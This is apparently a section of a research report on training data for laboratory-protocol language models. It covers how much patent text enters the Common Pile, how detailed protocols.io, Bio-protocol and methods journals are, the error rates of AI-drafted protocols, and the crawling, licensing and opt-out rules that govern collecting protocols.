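Common Corpus has about two trillion tokens and is, by its developers' account, the largest fully open training corpus. Langlais and colleagues divide it into six collections, covering government, culture, science, the web, code and structured data. None consists of patents, though the legal or scientific material could include some. The researchers also compared the corpus with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, a popular corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. A developer who relies only on crawling can therefore miss a lot of text that is free to use.

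### From a terabyte to 4% of training

The Common Pile shows most clearly what happens to patents between collection and training, because Kandpal and colleagues published the size of each source at every stage.

| Stage | Patent documents | Size | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 20.3 million | 1,003 GB | 13% |
| After filtering | 17.0 million | 661 GB | 36% |
| Used in training | About 4.3 million | 165 GB | 4.1% |

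Filtering removed a third of the patent text, but patents still grew from 13% of the corpus to 36% because the filters removed far more of the computer code, which shrank from 4,775 GB to 260 GB. Patents replaced code as the largest source.

The developers applied fewer filters to patents than to most web text. They removed very short documents and those whose words were too improbable, a sign of a bad scan, and deleted personal details such as email addresses. They also removed near-duplicates across the whole corpus. These steps eliminated 16% of the patents but 34% of the text, so the removed patents must have been unusually long, averaging about 105 kilobytes compared with 39 for those that remained.

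Duplicates may explain part of this. The USPTO publishes an application and, if it grants the patent, later publishes that too, usually with the same description. The claims may change, but they make up only about 9% of an average application. Even if the applicant rewrote every claim, the two versions would share about 91% of their text, just enough to count as duplicates under the 90% rule. Companies also file several patents with the same long description, a common practice in biotechnology. Removing these copies does little harm, because the remaining version still contains the examples.

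The filter for improbable words could do more damage. It may reject patents full of chemical names and DNA sequences, just as it may reject protocols dense with buffer names, and these patents tend to be long. If this filter removed much of the missing text, the Common Pile has lost original laboratory procedures along with the bad scans, and it has lost more from biology and chemistry than from other fields. The totals alone don't show how much text each filter removed.

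The largest cut came when the developers set the mixture weights. In a training run of a trillion tokens, they used only a quarter of the patent text that had passed the filters, while they used most of their smaller sources six times. Patents contributed 41.3 billion tokens, or 4.1% of the total, compared with 36% if every source had been used once. A second model was trained on two trillion tokens by repeating the same mixture, so its training covered at most half of the filtered patents.

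### Why the developers cut patents so sharply

One reason was size, since a full pass over the patents would have taken about 165 billion tokens, and six passes would have filled the entire run. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that patents were good training material, noting that patent text differs from ordinary language in wording, terminology and repetition. A drafter may write "said column" instead of "the column", or describe the same invention in the summary, the description and the claims.

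To set the weights, the developers trained trial models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each one on 28 billion tokens from a single source, then tested it on seven sets of questions. The amount of text in a source was a poor predictor of how well its model did. Besides patents, the sources limited to a quarter of a pass were government publications and books from the Library of Congress and the Biodiversity Heritage Library.

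The seven tests were a reasonable choice for a general model, but they are a poor way to judge the value of patents for laboratory work. Several test common sense about everyday objects and social situations. Others use school science questions or multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects. A model trained only on patents might correctly give the usual volume of a washing solution and still fail to predict what someone will do after dropping a plate. A trial on patents alone also can't measure how much they add to a mixture that already has plenty of ordinary English.

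Another experiment by the same developers suggests that a model can be trained on far more patent text without getting noticeably worse. They trained a model with seven billion parameters in three stages of equal length. Patents made up 67% of the text in the first stage. The second stage used the normal mixture, and the third used the sources the developers valued most, with no patents. In total, the model was trained on about 250 billion tokens of patents, nearly six times as many as it would have been using the normal mixture throughout. It averaged 53.5% on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, compared with 53.8% for a model trained with the same settings on the normal mixture.

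The comparison does not isolate the effect of patents, because the order and the other sources changed too. Good material in the last stage may have made up for a weak start. The comparison still weakens the case for keeping patents near 4% of training, at least if a developer puts them early. Developers tend to save their best text for the end of training, and the main Common Pile models finished with about 38 billion tokens of selected text that contained no patents.

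The weight given to patents depends on a model's purpose. Gebhart and Funk built SciTBERT in 2025 to compare patents with scientific papers, so they gave patents 35% of training and trained the model on the whole patent collection once. Neither 4% nor 35% measures how useful patents are in general. A developer building a laboratory assistant could reasonably choose a figure between the two.

### How many patents concern biology

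These totals cover every field of technology, and most patents have nothing to do with biology. Patent offices sort inventions with classification codes, so the relevant patents can be roughly counted. The code C12N covers microorganisms, enzymes and genetic engineering, and A61K covers medicines.

Freilich counted 1.16 million chemistry and biology patents from 1976 to May 2017, which sets an upper limit on the number of biology patents. Judging by its sequential patent numbers, the USPTO granted about 5.7 million ordinary patents in that period, so chemistry and biology together made up about 20%. A good part of that was plastics, fuels, paints and other chemistry. WIPO, which uses classification codes to divide patents into 35 technical fields, generally puts biotechnology at a few percent of applications and pharmaceuticals at a few percent more. Many pharmaceutical patents are mainly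 about making or mixing small molecules, so they contain less laboratory biology than their number suggests.

Counting patents by code also misses some biology. A patent on a better washing solution for minipreps would fall under C12N, but a patent on a laundry enzyme could have C11D, for detergents, as its main code. Its inventors may still have grown bacteria, extracted plasmids and purified a protein. Most patents have several codes, so counting every code finds more patents like the laundry enzyme one than counting only the first, but it also includes patents that mention an enzyme once and describe no experiment with it.

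One percent of the filtered patents in the Common Pile is about 170,000 documents. A quarter of a pass over them comes to roughly 410 million tokens in a trillion-token run. If biotechnology and pharmaceuticals together made up 6% of patents, they would supply about 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.25% of training. At Freilich's ceiling of 20%, the figure would be 8.3 billion, or 0.8%. These estimates count all the text in the patents, only part of which describes procedures, and they assume that patents in every field are equally long. Biology patents are probably longer than average, which would raise the figures, but the filters may have removed more of them, which would lower the figures.

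### What closed developers disclose

Companies that sell access to their models usually describe the training data in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. Readers cannot tell from these descriptions whether a company added patents in bulk, which parts of them it kept or how much weight it gave them.

OpenAI disclosed more about the training data for GPT-3, its large model of 2020. Dodge and colleagues summarise the mixture as about 60% filtered Common Crawl pages, 22% web pages chosen by another method, 16% books from two collections and 3% Wikipedia. None of these is a patent collection, so patents could enter only by chance through the crawled pages. OpenAI filtered those pages by how closely they resembled its chosen web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. Patents don't read much like any of these, so the filter may well have rejected most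 of them.

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a list of the websites they scraped most heavily. A patent site could appear on that list, but the list would not show how much of each patent remained after filtering or how often the model trained on it.

Large developers have good reasons to include patents. The text is free, the legal risk is low and the supply grows every week. Google is especially well placed, since it runs both Google Patents and the public dataset that Kandpal and colleagues used. The main reason for limiting patents also weakens as training runs grow. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models with published figures, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. One full pass over the Common Pile's filtered patents would make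 up about 1.2% of a 14-trillion-token run and 0.5% of a 36-trillion-token run. A company could therefore train on all 17 million documents and still give patents a much smaller share than the Common Pile's developers did with a quarter of them.

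## How detailed protocol repositories and methods journals are

Research papers, much like patents, describe routine methods only briefly. Protocol repositories and methods journals exist largely to supply the missing detail. How well they do so depends mostly on what the site or journal requires and who checks the submissions.

### How much papers omit

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Before starting each experiment, the team had to write a full protocol and get it through peer review. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write the protocol from the paper alone for any of the experiments, so it contacted the original authors. They were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no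 help or never replied. The team repeated only 50 experiments, from 23 papers, and missing detail was one of several obstacles.

The score was zero out of 193 partly because the standard was strict. The team wanted to repeat each experiment closely, including the analysis, and cancer experiments are much more complicated than a miniprep. A paper that fails this test may still tell an experienced biologist enough to do a similar experiment, but a beginner would learn much less from it.

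Some of the missing detail is in older papers, which authors often cite with phrases like "as previously described". Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut citations in the methods section*, found such citations in more than 90% of over 750 papers in neuroscience, biology and psychiatry. They traced these citations from 15 papers and found that some of the cited papers described the method well, while others were hard to identify or obtain, described it poorly, or cited yet another paper. Fewer than a quarter of the journals they checked had a policy on how to report previously described methods.

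A patient reader can follow such a trail, but a model may process the two papers billions of tokens apart during training, if the corpus contains both.

### What a protocols.io entry contains

Protocols.io started in 2014. According to ASAPbio's *protocols.io*, an entry in a directory of review services, one of the founders was frustrated that scientists had no central place to share corrections to published methods. The team later concluded that most papers don't describe their methods adequately. The company has a business interest in that conclusion, but the cancer project's experience supports it.

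An author fills in a form with fields for a description, general guidelines, warnings and things to do before starting. Each reagent can have its own record, with a supplier, a catalogue number and a web link. The steps are in order, and the author can group them into sections or split the procedure into alternative branches. A miniprep might branch after the first spin, with one path for plasmids that bacteria carry in hundreds of copies and another for those they carry in only a few. Each step also stores which step came before it, so software can rebuild the order even if conversion to plain text loses the step numbers.

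Authors can leave most of these fields empty. They can publish an entry without warnings, guidelines or a list of reagents, and mention materials only in the steps that use them. In *How to share your research protocols and methods openly*, McCabe (2026), who works for protocols.io, advises authors to give lot numbers, buffer recipes, the time and temperature of each step, the expected result at critical points and tips for troubleshooting. Authors don't have to follow this advice, but one who followed all of it would cover every item on the detail checklist.

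After publishing an entry, authors can post new versions while the old ones stay available, and other users can copy the entry and adapt it. Under the site's *Code of Conduct*, any registered user can comment on a whole protocol or a single step, either publicly or in a private message to its owner. If a one-minute spin is too short, for example, a user can post the correction beside that step.

Few entries seem to get such corrections. In an undated listing, ASAPbio puts the number of protocols with comments between 100 and 1,000. Even 1,000 would be about a ninth of the 9,000 protocols that were public when O'Donoghue and colleagues used the site. Users can also press a "works for me" button, but one public entry, on mapping trees for leaf collection, had 176 views, 118 exports, one comment and no "works for me" votes. These counts don't show whether the other readers succeeded, failed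 or never tried the protocol.

Users of protocols.io can run a protocol as a checklist at the bench, and the site records the changes they make, according to *Explore features of protocols.io platform*. These records are useful for writing a troubleshooting section because they show where users departed from the instructions. Most people can't see them, though, because they are saved in the user's own files and shared only if the user chooses.

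Protocols.io does not peer-review entries itself. Its staff screen new protocols for spam, pseudoscience and content that may pose a health risk, but they don't judge whether a method works. Journals have reviewed some entries, and users can filter for these. In the ASAPbio listing, the team defends its approach by pointing out that reviewers of molecular biology papers hardly ever repeat the experiments. On this view, scientists verify a method by using it and building on it over the years. This is a fair criticism of peer review, but later readers benefit from those years of use only if users report back, and most apparently don't.

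### How many entries there are and how good they are

*ProtoMed-LLM* (Yi, Lim and Yoon, 2024) puts the number of public protocols on protocols.io at more than 15,000. Springer Nature, the academic publisher that bought the site in 2023, listed "1700+" public protocols and more than 73,100 private ones in its June 2024 announcement, *Springer Nature makes open research easier for authors via simplified protocols offering*. The "1700+" must be missing a zero, because the company counted over 155,000 protocols and methods in total, and subtracting the private protocols and the 65,000 from its books and journals leaves about 17,000. By December 2025 the number of public protocols had passed 23,000, according to *Springer Nature helps streamline researcher workflows and boost open sharing* (2025).

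The total grew by about 6,000 in eighteen months, and at the same pace it would be near 27,000 by the end of 2026. The earlier rise from 9,000 to 17,000 in about a year looks too fast by comparison, so the 9,000 was probably an old or partial count.

Some of the growth came from Springer Nature moving the contents of an older repository, Protocol Exchange, to protocols.io. Protocol Exchange's editors did not review or edit submissions either, but they screened them for non-scientific content and for health and biosecurity risks.

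In mid-2024 the site held more than four private protocols for every public one. Every entry starts out private, and a laboratory has little reason to publish half-finished notes that its members already understand. The public entries are therefore probably tidier than the private ones, but they still vary a great deal. O'Donoghue and colleagues kept only protocols that were about biology, reproducible and difficult enough for their purposes, so their average of 12.5 steps applies to those better protocols rather than to the whole site. When Yi and colleagues tried to sort every step into a fixed set of laboratory actions, such as centrifuging or washing, they had to add categories for steps that were too ambiguous to classify, text in other languages and text that contained no action. They also found duplicates and entries with empty steps.

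Protocols also vary in length because some tasks need fewer steps. "Lysis Buffer (20 mL)" has three steps because it is a recipe for a single solution. In a count of protocols, it counts the same as a procedure that takes a week.

### Bio-protocol

Postdoctoral researchers at Stanford started Bio-protocol in 2011, and it works like a conventional journal. Authors submit on their own initiative, by invitation, or because an editor at a partner journal, such as *Science* or *eLife*, recommended them. According to Bio-protocol's *Protocol Submission Procedure*, staff first check that the manuscript follows the template and has all the required sections. Three reviewers then read it, usually within four weeks, and look at it again after the author revises it.

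Most of the reviewers and editors are postdocs and junior faculty members, according to the member directory of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). They are a sensible choice because people at that stage still do or supervise experiments every week and are likely to notice a missing incubation time. However, they review the text without carrying out the procedure.

Bio-protocol requires evidence, beyond the procedure itself, that a protocol works, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three ways to provide it. Authors can cite a paper or preprint of their own that used the protocol, cite someone else's, or include solid data in the manuscript. A protocols.io entry needs no such evidence, and a prophetic example in a patent has none by definition. Even a paper shows only that a method worked for its authors, not that the written version includes everything they did.

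Bio-protocol also tries not to publish protocols that it or another protocol journal has already described, unless the new version differs in an important way, so it would probably reject a plain miniprep. Routine techniques therefore tend to appear inside protocols for something else, as the miniprep does in Foo and Oliferenko's instructions for making fats visible in yeast. A search of a corpus for protocols with "miniprep" in the title would miss most of the good descriptions.

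Bio-protocol is much smaller than protocols.io. Its undated COPE entry lists about 5,000 protocols and more than 15,000 contributors. The total may be higher by now, since the journal has continued to publish twice a month, most recently on 20 November 2026 (volume 16, issue 22).

The Bio-protocol name also covers unreviewed work. The journal's organisation runs a second site, Bio-protocol Exchange, which hosts preprints (manuscripts posted before peer review). According to the site's FAQ, the basic condition for posting a protocol is that it will be useful to other life scientists. A developer who labels everything from Bio-protocol as reviewed and validated would mislabel these preprints.

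### Five other collections

The older methods journals grew out of laboratory manuals. The book series Methods in Molecular Biology began in 1983. The first Current Protocols title followed a few years later, as a loose-leaf manual that laboratories updated by adding pages. Nature Protocols and Cold Spring Harbor Protocols began in 2006, and STAR Protocols in 2020. The sizes and lengths in the table are approximate.

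| Collection | Size | Review | Typical length | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Protocols | A few thousand articles | Outside reviewers | Often 20 pages or more | Usually a table of problems, causes and solutions |
| STAR Protocols | A few thousand articles | Outside reviewers | 10 to 30 pages | Standard section of problems and possible solutions |
| Current Protocols | Around 20,000 procedures, several to an article | Editors and outside reviewers | 10 to 40 pages | Usually in a commentary after the steps |
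| Methods in Molecular Biology | Tens of thousands of chapters | Mainly the editors of each volume | 10 to 20 pages | In numbered notes at the end |
| Cold Spring Harbor Protocols | A few thousand articles | Editors and reviewers | Under 10 pages | Separate section in many protocols |

The sizes of these collections are hard to compare because publishers count different things. One Current Protocols article may contain a basic procedure, two alternatives and a recipe for making the starting material, and the publisher can count that as one item or four. Springer Nature's 65,000 protocols and methods come from both its books and its journals. Nature Protocols has published only a few thousand, so most of the 65,000 must be chapters from Methods in Molecular Biology.

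Where a collection puts its troubleshooting advice also affects whether that advice reaches a training corpus intact. In Methods in Molecular Biology, a step may end with "see Note 7", with the warning several pages later. Splitting long documents into shorter pieces before training can separate the step from its warning. Nature Protocols often puts its advice in a table, which some extractors drop. STAR Protocols describes each problem and its possible solution in ordinary paragraphs, so its advice is the most likely to reach the corpus intact.

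All five collections offer more help with failed experiments than a typical research paper does, but most of the journals Giraldo and colleagues reviewed did not require troubleshooting advice. A standard heading encourages authors to include some, though they may have little to offer.

### The same extraction in a repository and a journal

Suppose a doctoral student posts the laboratory's miniprep protocol on protocols.io. The entry has twelve steps and fills less than a page. It names the strain and the kit, and gives the volume of each solution. The student writes "spin at 13,000 rpm", as people in the laboratory say it. Rotors of different sizes produce different forces at the same speed, so a reader with another centrifuge can't be sure of matching the force. The last step is to measure the DNA, but the entry doesn't say how much to expect.

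Another user has commented on the eighth step. The kit's washing solution arrives as a concentrate, and someone has to add ethanol to the bottle before its first use. Somebody in the student's laboratory did that months ago, so the student didn't think to mention it. Without the ethanol, the wash carries the DNA off the column, and the beginner ends up with a tube of almost pure water.

A full journal protocol for the same procedure would give the spin as a force, 13,000 times gravity. It would also include the time required (40 minutes), a safe stopping point, the expected yield (5 to 10 µg of DNA) and a photograph of a good result on a gel. A short table at the end would list the missing ethanol as one cause of a low yield, and rough mixing as the usual cause of contamination with pieces of the bacterium's own chromosome.

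| Item | Repository entry | Journal protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Strain, kit and catalogue number | The same, plus equipment and recipes for the broth and gel |
| Quantities | Volume for every solution | Volume for every solution |
| Conditions | Growth temperature, spin speed without the force | Temperature, shaking speed, force of each spin |
| Order | Numbered steps | Numbered steps with a safe pause |
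| Timing | Length of each spin | Length of each spin and the total |
| Checks of success | DNA measurement with no expected value | Expected yield, purity and gel photograph |
| Troubleshooting | One comment from another user | Table of common problems |

The two versions hardly differ in the first four rows, since a careful student can record volumes as well as a professor can. The journal version is better mainly at the end, where the author has to know what other people get wrong and an editor or reviewer is likely to ask about it. A text-only copy of the repository entry might lose the comment, because many extractors treat comments as clutter, and the entry would then have nothing on troubleshooting.

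Both examples are invented, and the journal version is a little unrealistic, because few journals today would publish a protocol for something so ordinary. A reader is more likely to find that level of detail in an old manual or the kit's handbook.

### What a good protocol still leaves out

The cancer project gives some idea of the limits of careful writing. Its protocols had passed peer review, often with help from the scientists who did the original experiments. Errington and colleagues report that 67% of the protocols still needed changes once the laboratory work began, and that the team could make only 41% of those changes. The problems included cells that grew too slowly and treatments that had no effect, which nobody could have predicted from the written protocols.

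Some gaps are deliberate. A manufacturer may keep the exact recipe for a kit's solutions secret, so a protocol can name the bottle but not list its contents. Other gaps exist because some skills are hard to put into words. A protocol can give the number of times to turn a tube over, but a short video would better show how fast to turn it and how the liquid should look when it is ready.

Protocols also contain ordinary mistakes. For *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed protocols written by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and collected 259 cases with errors that needed correcting. The experts were looking for flawed protocols, so the count doesn't measure how common errors are, but real errors are evidently easy enough to find, at least in student work.

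Even a protocol without errors describes someone else's experiment. A scientist who wants to use it may have a different centrifuge, twice as many samples or a strain that grows more slowly, and changing one step can disrupt a later one. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this with records from Benchling, which makes laboratory software. They compared 96 published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own work, and turned the differences into 149 questions. Interpreting results was the main subject of 35 questions and troubleshooting of 29, together 43% of the set. These are the last two items on the checklist, where written protocols are weakest.

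Sivakumar and colleagues tested nine language models on questions about adapting published protocols. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the marks, although it had the published protocol and could search the internet. The models did worse on questions that called for tacit knowledge, such as knowing which approach an expert would try first. The researchers chose hard questions and did not test human scientists on them, so the score is weak evidence of how a model compares with a person. But the questions would have been much easier if the published protocols had contained everything needed to adapt them.

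### Protocols drafted by AI

In December 2025 protocols.io added several generative AI tools. An author can type a request and get a draft protocol, with suggestions for reducing errors, or upload a Word or PDF file and get back structured steps. According to Springer Nature's press release, other tools suggest solutions to common problems, summarise readers' comments and translate protocols. The company says the new features will make research more reproducible but gives no error rates.

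Converting existing files could do a lot of good, because many laboratories keep years of tested methods in Word documents that nobody has had time to put on a public site. The main danger is losing details in the process. In 2023, O'Donoghue and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 100 protocols into code-like lists of actions, and a laboratory scientist checked the results line by line. Fifty-nine needed no changes, and 24 needed corrections to one to three lines. Most mistakes were missing units, which a competent scientist could usually work out. The more serious ones left out how to handle a sample or what a buffer contained.

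GPT-4 is very old, but newer systems also omit and invent details. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) covers 100 attempts by ten AI systems to reconstruct common DNA-sequencing protocols. In 88 attempts, the system missed information it could have recovered, and in 77 it added something the evidence did not support. Both counts include attempts with even one small discrepancy, so they show that errors are widespread but not that most of the protocols would fail.

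Drafting a protocol from a short request is riskier, because the model has to supply whatever the request leaves out. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a similar skill by introducing one fault into each of a set of sound protocols and asking AI systems to find and repair it. A repair earned full marks if it solved the problem and was scientifically consistent with the original, and half marks if it nearly did. The table gives the best average score out of 100 among general-purpose systems, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average score for the researchers' own specialised system.

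| Damage | Example | Best general-purpose system | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 61 | 64 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | Samples prepared for one number, reagents for another | 57 | 72 |
| Missing step | No step to stop a reaction before washing | 39 | 44 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" | 31 | 35 |

When a protocol contradicts itself, the rest of the text usually shows which of the two numbers is right. When a volume has been deleted, the text may hold no trace of it, and then even an expert can only suggest a reasonable value. Stronger models will probably spot more of the faults, but they can't recover a number that the text no longer implies. The specialised system is supposed to leave such gaps open for a person to fill. A drafting tool that did the same would produce less impressive but more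 trustworthy protocols.

Checking can help with other kinds of error. *PRISM* (2026) had models write protocols for qPCR, which measures the amount of a particular DNA sequence in a sample, and counted the actions they added or left out. Several AI agents with separate roles did better than a single model. In *AI Protocol Generator Add on*, eLabNext, another maker of laboratory software, also advises users to check every protocol its tool generates against sources they trust before using it in an experiment.

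The effect on a repository depends largely on whether the author has done the experiment. Someone who runs minipreps every week will notice if the draft gives 25 µL instead of 250 µL, and may find its reminder to add the total time useful. Someone who has never done one may publish the draft unchanged. That entry could score seven out of seven on the detail checklist, with an expected yield and a list of problems, even though nobody has followed the steps. It would resemble a prophetic example in a patent, but without the verb tense that marks such examples as untested. The student's entry would be more reliable, though it would look worse because it omits the centrifuge force and has only one useful comment.

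Springer Nature updated its AI policy in September 2026. Feng (2026) reports in *施普林格·自然更新AI政策* ("Springer Nature updates its AI policy") that the company treats AI help with language as fairly low-risk, but asks for closer assessment, human oversight and openness when AI suggests methods. The policy assigns duties to authors, reviewers and editors. An ordinary protocols.io entry has no reviewer or editor, so these safeguards depend almost entirely on the author.

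Selecting protocols that somebody has demonstrably used, such as those a published study cites as its method, would be more useful than excluding everything published after December 2025 to avoid machine-written text. The date cutoff would lose thousands of good entries and still let in some machine-written ones, since scientists could paste chatbot text into the form long before the site had its own tool. Bio-protocol already asks for evidence of use, but on protocols.io a developer would have to look for it one entry at a time.

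## What crawlers, licences and interfaces let developers collect from protocol sites

A developer who wants to train a model on protocols needs to know whether software can download the page, whether the site's operator objects, and whether the law or the author's licence allows training on the text. The answers can differ for a single page. For example, any browser can open the doctoral student's miniprep entry on protocols.io, and the student may have published it under a licence that lets everyone copy and adapt it, but the site forbids training on it.

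### Downloading a page

Protocols.io has made downloading easy since its early days. *Protocols.io* (Teytelman, Stoliartchouk and colleagues, 2016), a paper written partly by the site's founders, explains that anyone can read the public protocols without an account. Readers can also export each one as a PDF or as JSON, a format that keeps the steps and other fields separate.

Logins and paywalls stop crawlers regardless of what the crawlers' owners intend, as do services that recognise crawlers and refuse to send them pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

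A crawler can also save only part of a file. Common Crawl cut files off at one mebibyte until March 2025, when it raised the limit to five, according to a correction appended to Xue's *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (2024), a post on its blog. The text of a miniprep protocol is far smaller than either limit, but a PDF with a dozen photographs of gels can easily exceed one mebibyte, and a truncated PDF may not open.

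### Requests and contracts

Most site owners use robots.txt, a plain text file, to state which crawlers may visit which parts of their site. Two lines are enough to turn away CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Xue points out that those lines also keep the site out of search tools built on Common Crawl, so an owner who objects only to training may lose some readers too.

*Rights Reservation*, guidance from STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, describes other weaknesses of robots.txt. A site owner has to name every crawler it wants to treat differently, and new ones keep appearing. A crawler's programmer can ignore the file, which also has no effect on copies of a protocol posted to other websites. Some companies have made it easier to refuse only AI training. Google, for example, lets a site opt out of certain AI uses by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt, while staying in its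 search results.

The llms.txt file is newer and less settled. Jeremy Howard, a software developer, proposed it in September 2024 as a short guide to the pages most useful to a language model. Some sites now also put rules in it, though Howard did not design it for refusing permission. A crawler that checks only robots.txt will never read those rules. According to Xue, Common Crawl in early 2024 could not detect many opt-outs that sites placed in separate files. Its archive preserved opt-outs in a page's own code or in the headers that a server sends with the page, so a developer who used the archive years later could still find and respect them.

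Terms of service can be much more specific, because a site can set any conditions it likes. They are meant to work as a contract, which requires some form of agreement. Courts are more willing to enforce terms that a person has accepted by clicking a button than terms behind a link at the bottom of a page, and a crawler usually doesn't click to accept anything.

| Instrument | What it can control | How far it binds |
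|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers fetch which pages | A request that reputable crawlers follow; it may have legal weight in the EU |
| llms.txt | Anything the site writes in it | An informal request that many crawlers may never read |
| Terms of service | Access to the site and use of its content | A contract, if the visitor agreed to it |
| Creative Commons licence | Copying, sharing and adapting a work | Enforceable where the use needs copyright permission |

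### Copyright and training

Training involves copying, so copyright law applies even when no site has objected. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) says that US courts decide case by case whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The matter was still open in August 2026, when STM joined two other publishers' groups in a brief opposing a developer's attempt to win a case about copyrighted books without a trial.

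A copyright exception in European Union law lets people use software to analyse works they can lawfully access. Copyright holders can opt out of uses other than scientific research, for example in machine-readable form. Lawyers still disagree about how much of AI training the exception covers and what counts as a valid opt-out. Developers who signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to obey refusals in robots.txt.

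Developers can also reword protocols, as they can patents, because copyright doesn't cover the procedure itself. Protocols are short and language models now rewrite text cheaply, but the rewriting system still has to copy the original to process it.

### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

The most detailed measurements are now more than two years old. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains from January 2016 to April 2024. These domains had supplied text to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

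A site counted as restricted if its robots.txt fully excluded the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive. Restricted sites held about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. The increase began right after OpenAI and Google published separate names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block those crawlers specifically.

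These figures overstate what any one developer lost. Of the tokens in C4's largest domains, 25.9% came from sites that refused OpenAI's crawlers, but only 13.3% came from sites that refused Common Crawl's and 1.0% from sites that refused Google's search crawler. The Common Crawl figure matters most for open corpora, since most of them start from Common Crawl data. The restrictions affect future collections, but they came too late to remove anything from C4 itself, which dates from 2019.

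The increase was largest among news sites. Longpre and colleagues expected another 2 to 4% of all tokens to become off limits by April 2025. Their forecast is not very reliable because it is based on one exceptional year, and it also predates Cloudflare's change.

Scholarly sites also have reason to block crawlers because heavy traffic can overwhelm them. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90% of the 66 repositories that replied reported aggressive bots, which often slowed their services or took them offline. Repositories with a bot problem were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. A repository that is willing to let models train on its protocols may still block crawlers to keep its server running.

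### The training ban at protocols.io

In its *llms.txt* file, as stored in July 2026, protocols.io welcomes software that crawls and indexes its public protocols or retrieves them to help answer a question. It prohibits anyone from using them to train, fine-tune or improve an AI model at any stage. The site also asks AI systems that draw on a protocol to give its title and DOI, a permanent identifier for a published document.

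Crawling therefore doesn't itself violate the file's terms. Common Crawl could archive the student's page for search and research, but a developer who later trained on that archive would violate the terms, perhaps without ever having seen the file.

Protocols.io acknowledges that authors may publish under Creative Commons licences, but maintains that these cover reuse by people and researchers and don't permit machine learning unless the permission is explicit. Creative Commons is the nonprofit that writes these standard licences. Its CC BY licence lets anyone share and adapt a work if they credit the author. Other versions add conditions, such as a ban on commercial use (NC) or on sharing adaptations (ND).

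Protocols.io has a reasonable case. An author who chose CC BY in 2016 was probably thinking of other scientists. Creative Commons accepts in its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, that its earlier advice assumed reuse by people and fits machine use less well. A model also can't easily credit the student when it gives instructions for a miniprep, because tracing an answer to particular training documents is still an unsolved problem. And a licence on the text doesn't oblige protocols.io to serve its pages to every crawler.

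The wording of CC BY supports the view that it permits training. It lets people copy, share and adapt the material, with no exception for machine learning. Authors don't need to list training as a permitted use, just as they don't need to list photocopying. Kandpal and colleagues took this view when they built the Common Pile, noting that most open licences apply to all media and formats, including ones that don't exist yet. They conceded that an author who chose an open licence hadn't necessarily considered training.

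The permission also comes from the author, not the website, because the Creative Commons legal text automatically gives everyone who receives the work an offer directly from the person who licensed it. Another clause bars people who reuse the work from adding terms that restrict what later recipients may do under the licence. That clause may not bind protocols.io if the student gave the company separate permission to host the protocol, since the company then doesn't rely on CC BY. Even then, the company can't withdraw what the student granted to everyone else. Creative Commons states that its licences can't be revoked, except for someone who breaks their conditions.

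A licence may not stop developers from training on a protocol, because Creative Commons licences apply only where a use would otherwise infringe copyright. If a court decides that training is fair use, a developer doesn't need the licence and isn't bound by its conditions. Creative Commons (2025) concludes that training is often lawful without a licence and that choosing a stricter one is not an effective way to prevent it. The organisation promotes open licences and would be unlikely to recommend strict ones, but its argument follows from how the licences work.

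For developers who want to be careful anyway, Creative Commons suggests crediting authors with a link to the source of the training data, keeping NC works out of commercial models and leaving out ND works altogether. It interprets the licences as requiring credit only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that trained on the student's protocol and kept its dataset private might therefore owe no credit, unless the model later reproduced the text.

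The note from protocols.io probably misdescribes CC BY. It is more accurate for NC licences, at least for a company that sells its model and can't rely on a copyright exception. The ban makes the site's wishes clear, and a developer who cares about good relations with scientists has reason to respect it. Its legal force in the EU is less clear, because the right to opt out there belongs to the copyright holder, normally the protocol's author, who may not know that the site has opted out on their behalf.

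Creative Commons is working on a separate tool, CC Signals, that will let people state how they want AI systems to use their work. If the student had been able to attach such a signal to the miniprep protocol, nobody would have to guess the student's wishes about AI use from a licence written for other purposes.

### A programming interface and a connector for agents

Registered users can get protocols in a much cleaner form than a crawler can. Their programs can request an entry through the site's programming interface and receive its materials, warnings and steps as separate pieces of data, without using an extractor.

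Developers need an access token to use the protocols.io API, which limits the rate of requests, with a stricter limit for PDFs. These limits protect the servers but do little to prevent bulk copying, because the collection is small. At one request every five seconds, a program could fetch 23,000 protocols in about 32 hours. The API is the easiest way to get clean data, but registered users have presumably accepted the company's terms, so they would find it harder than other developers to claim not to know the rules.

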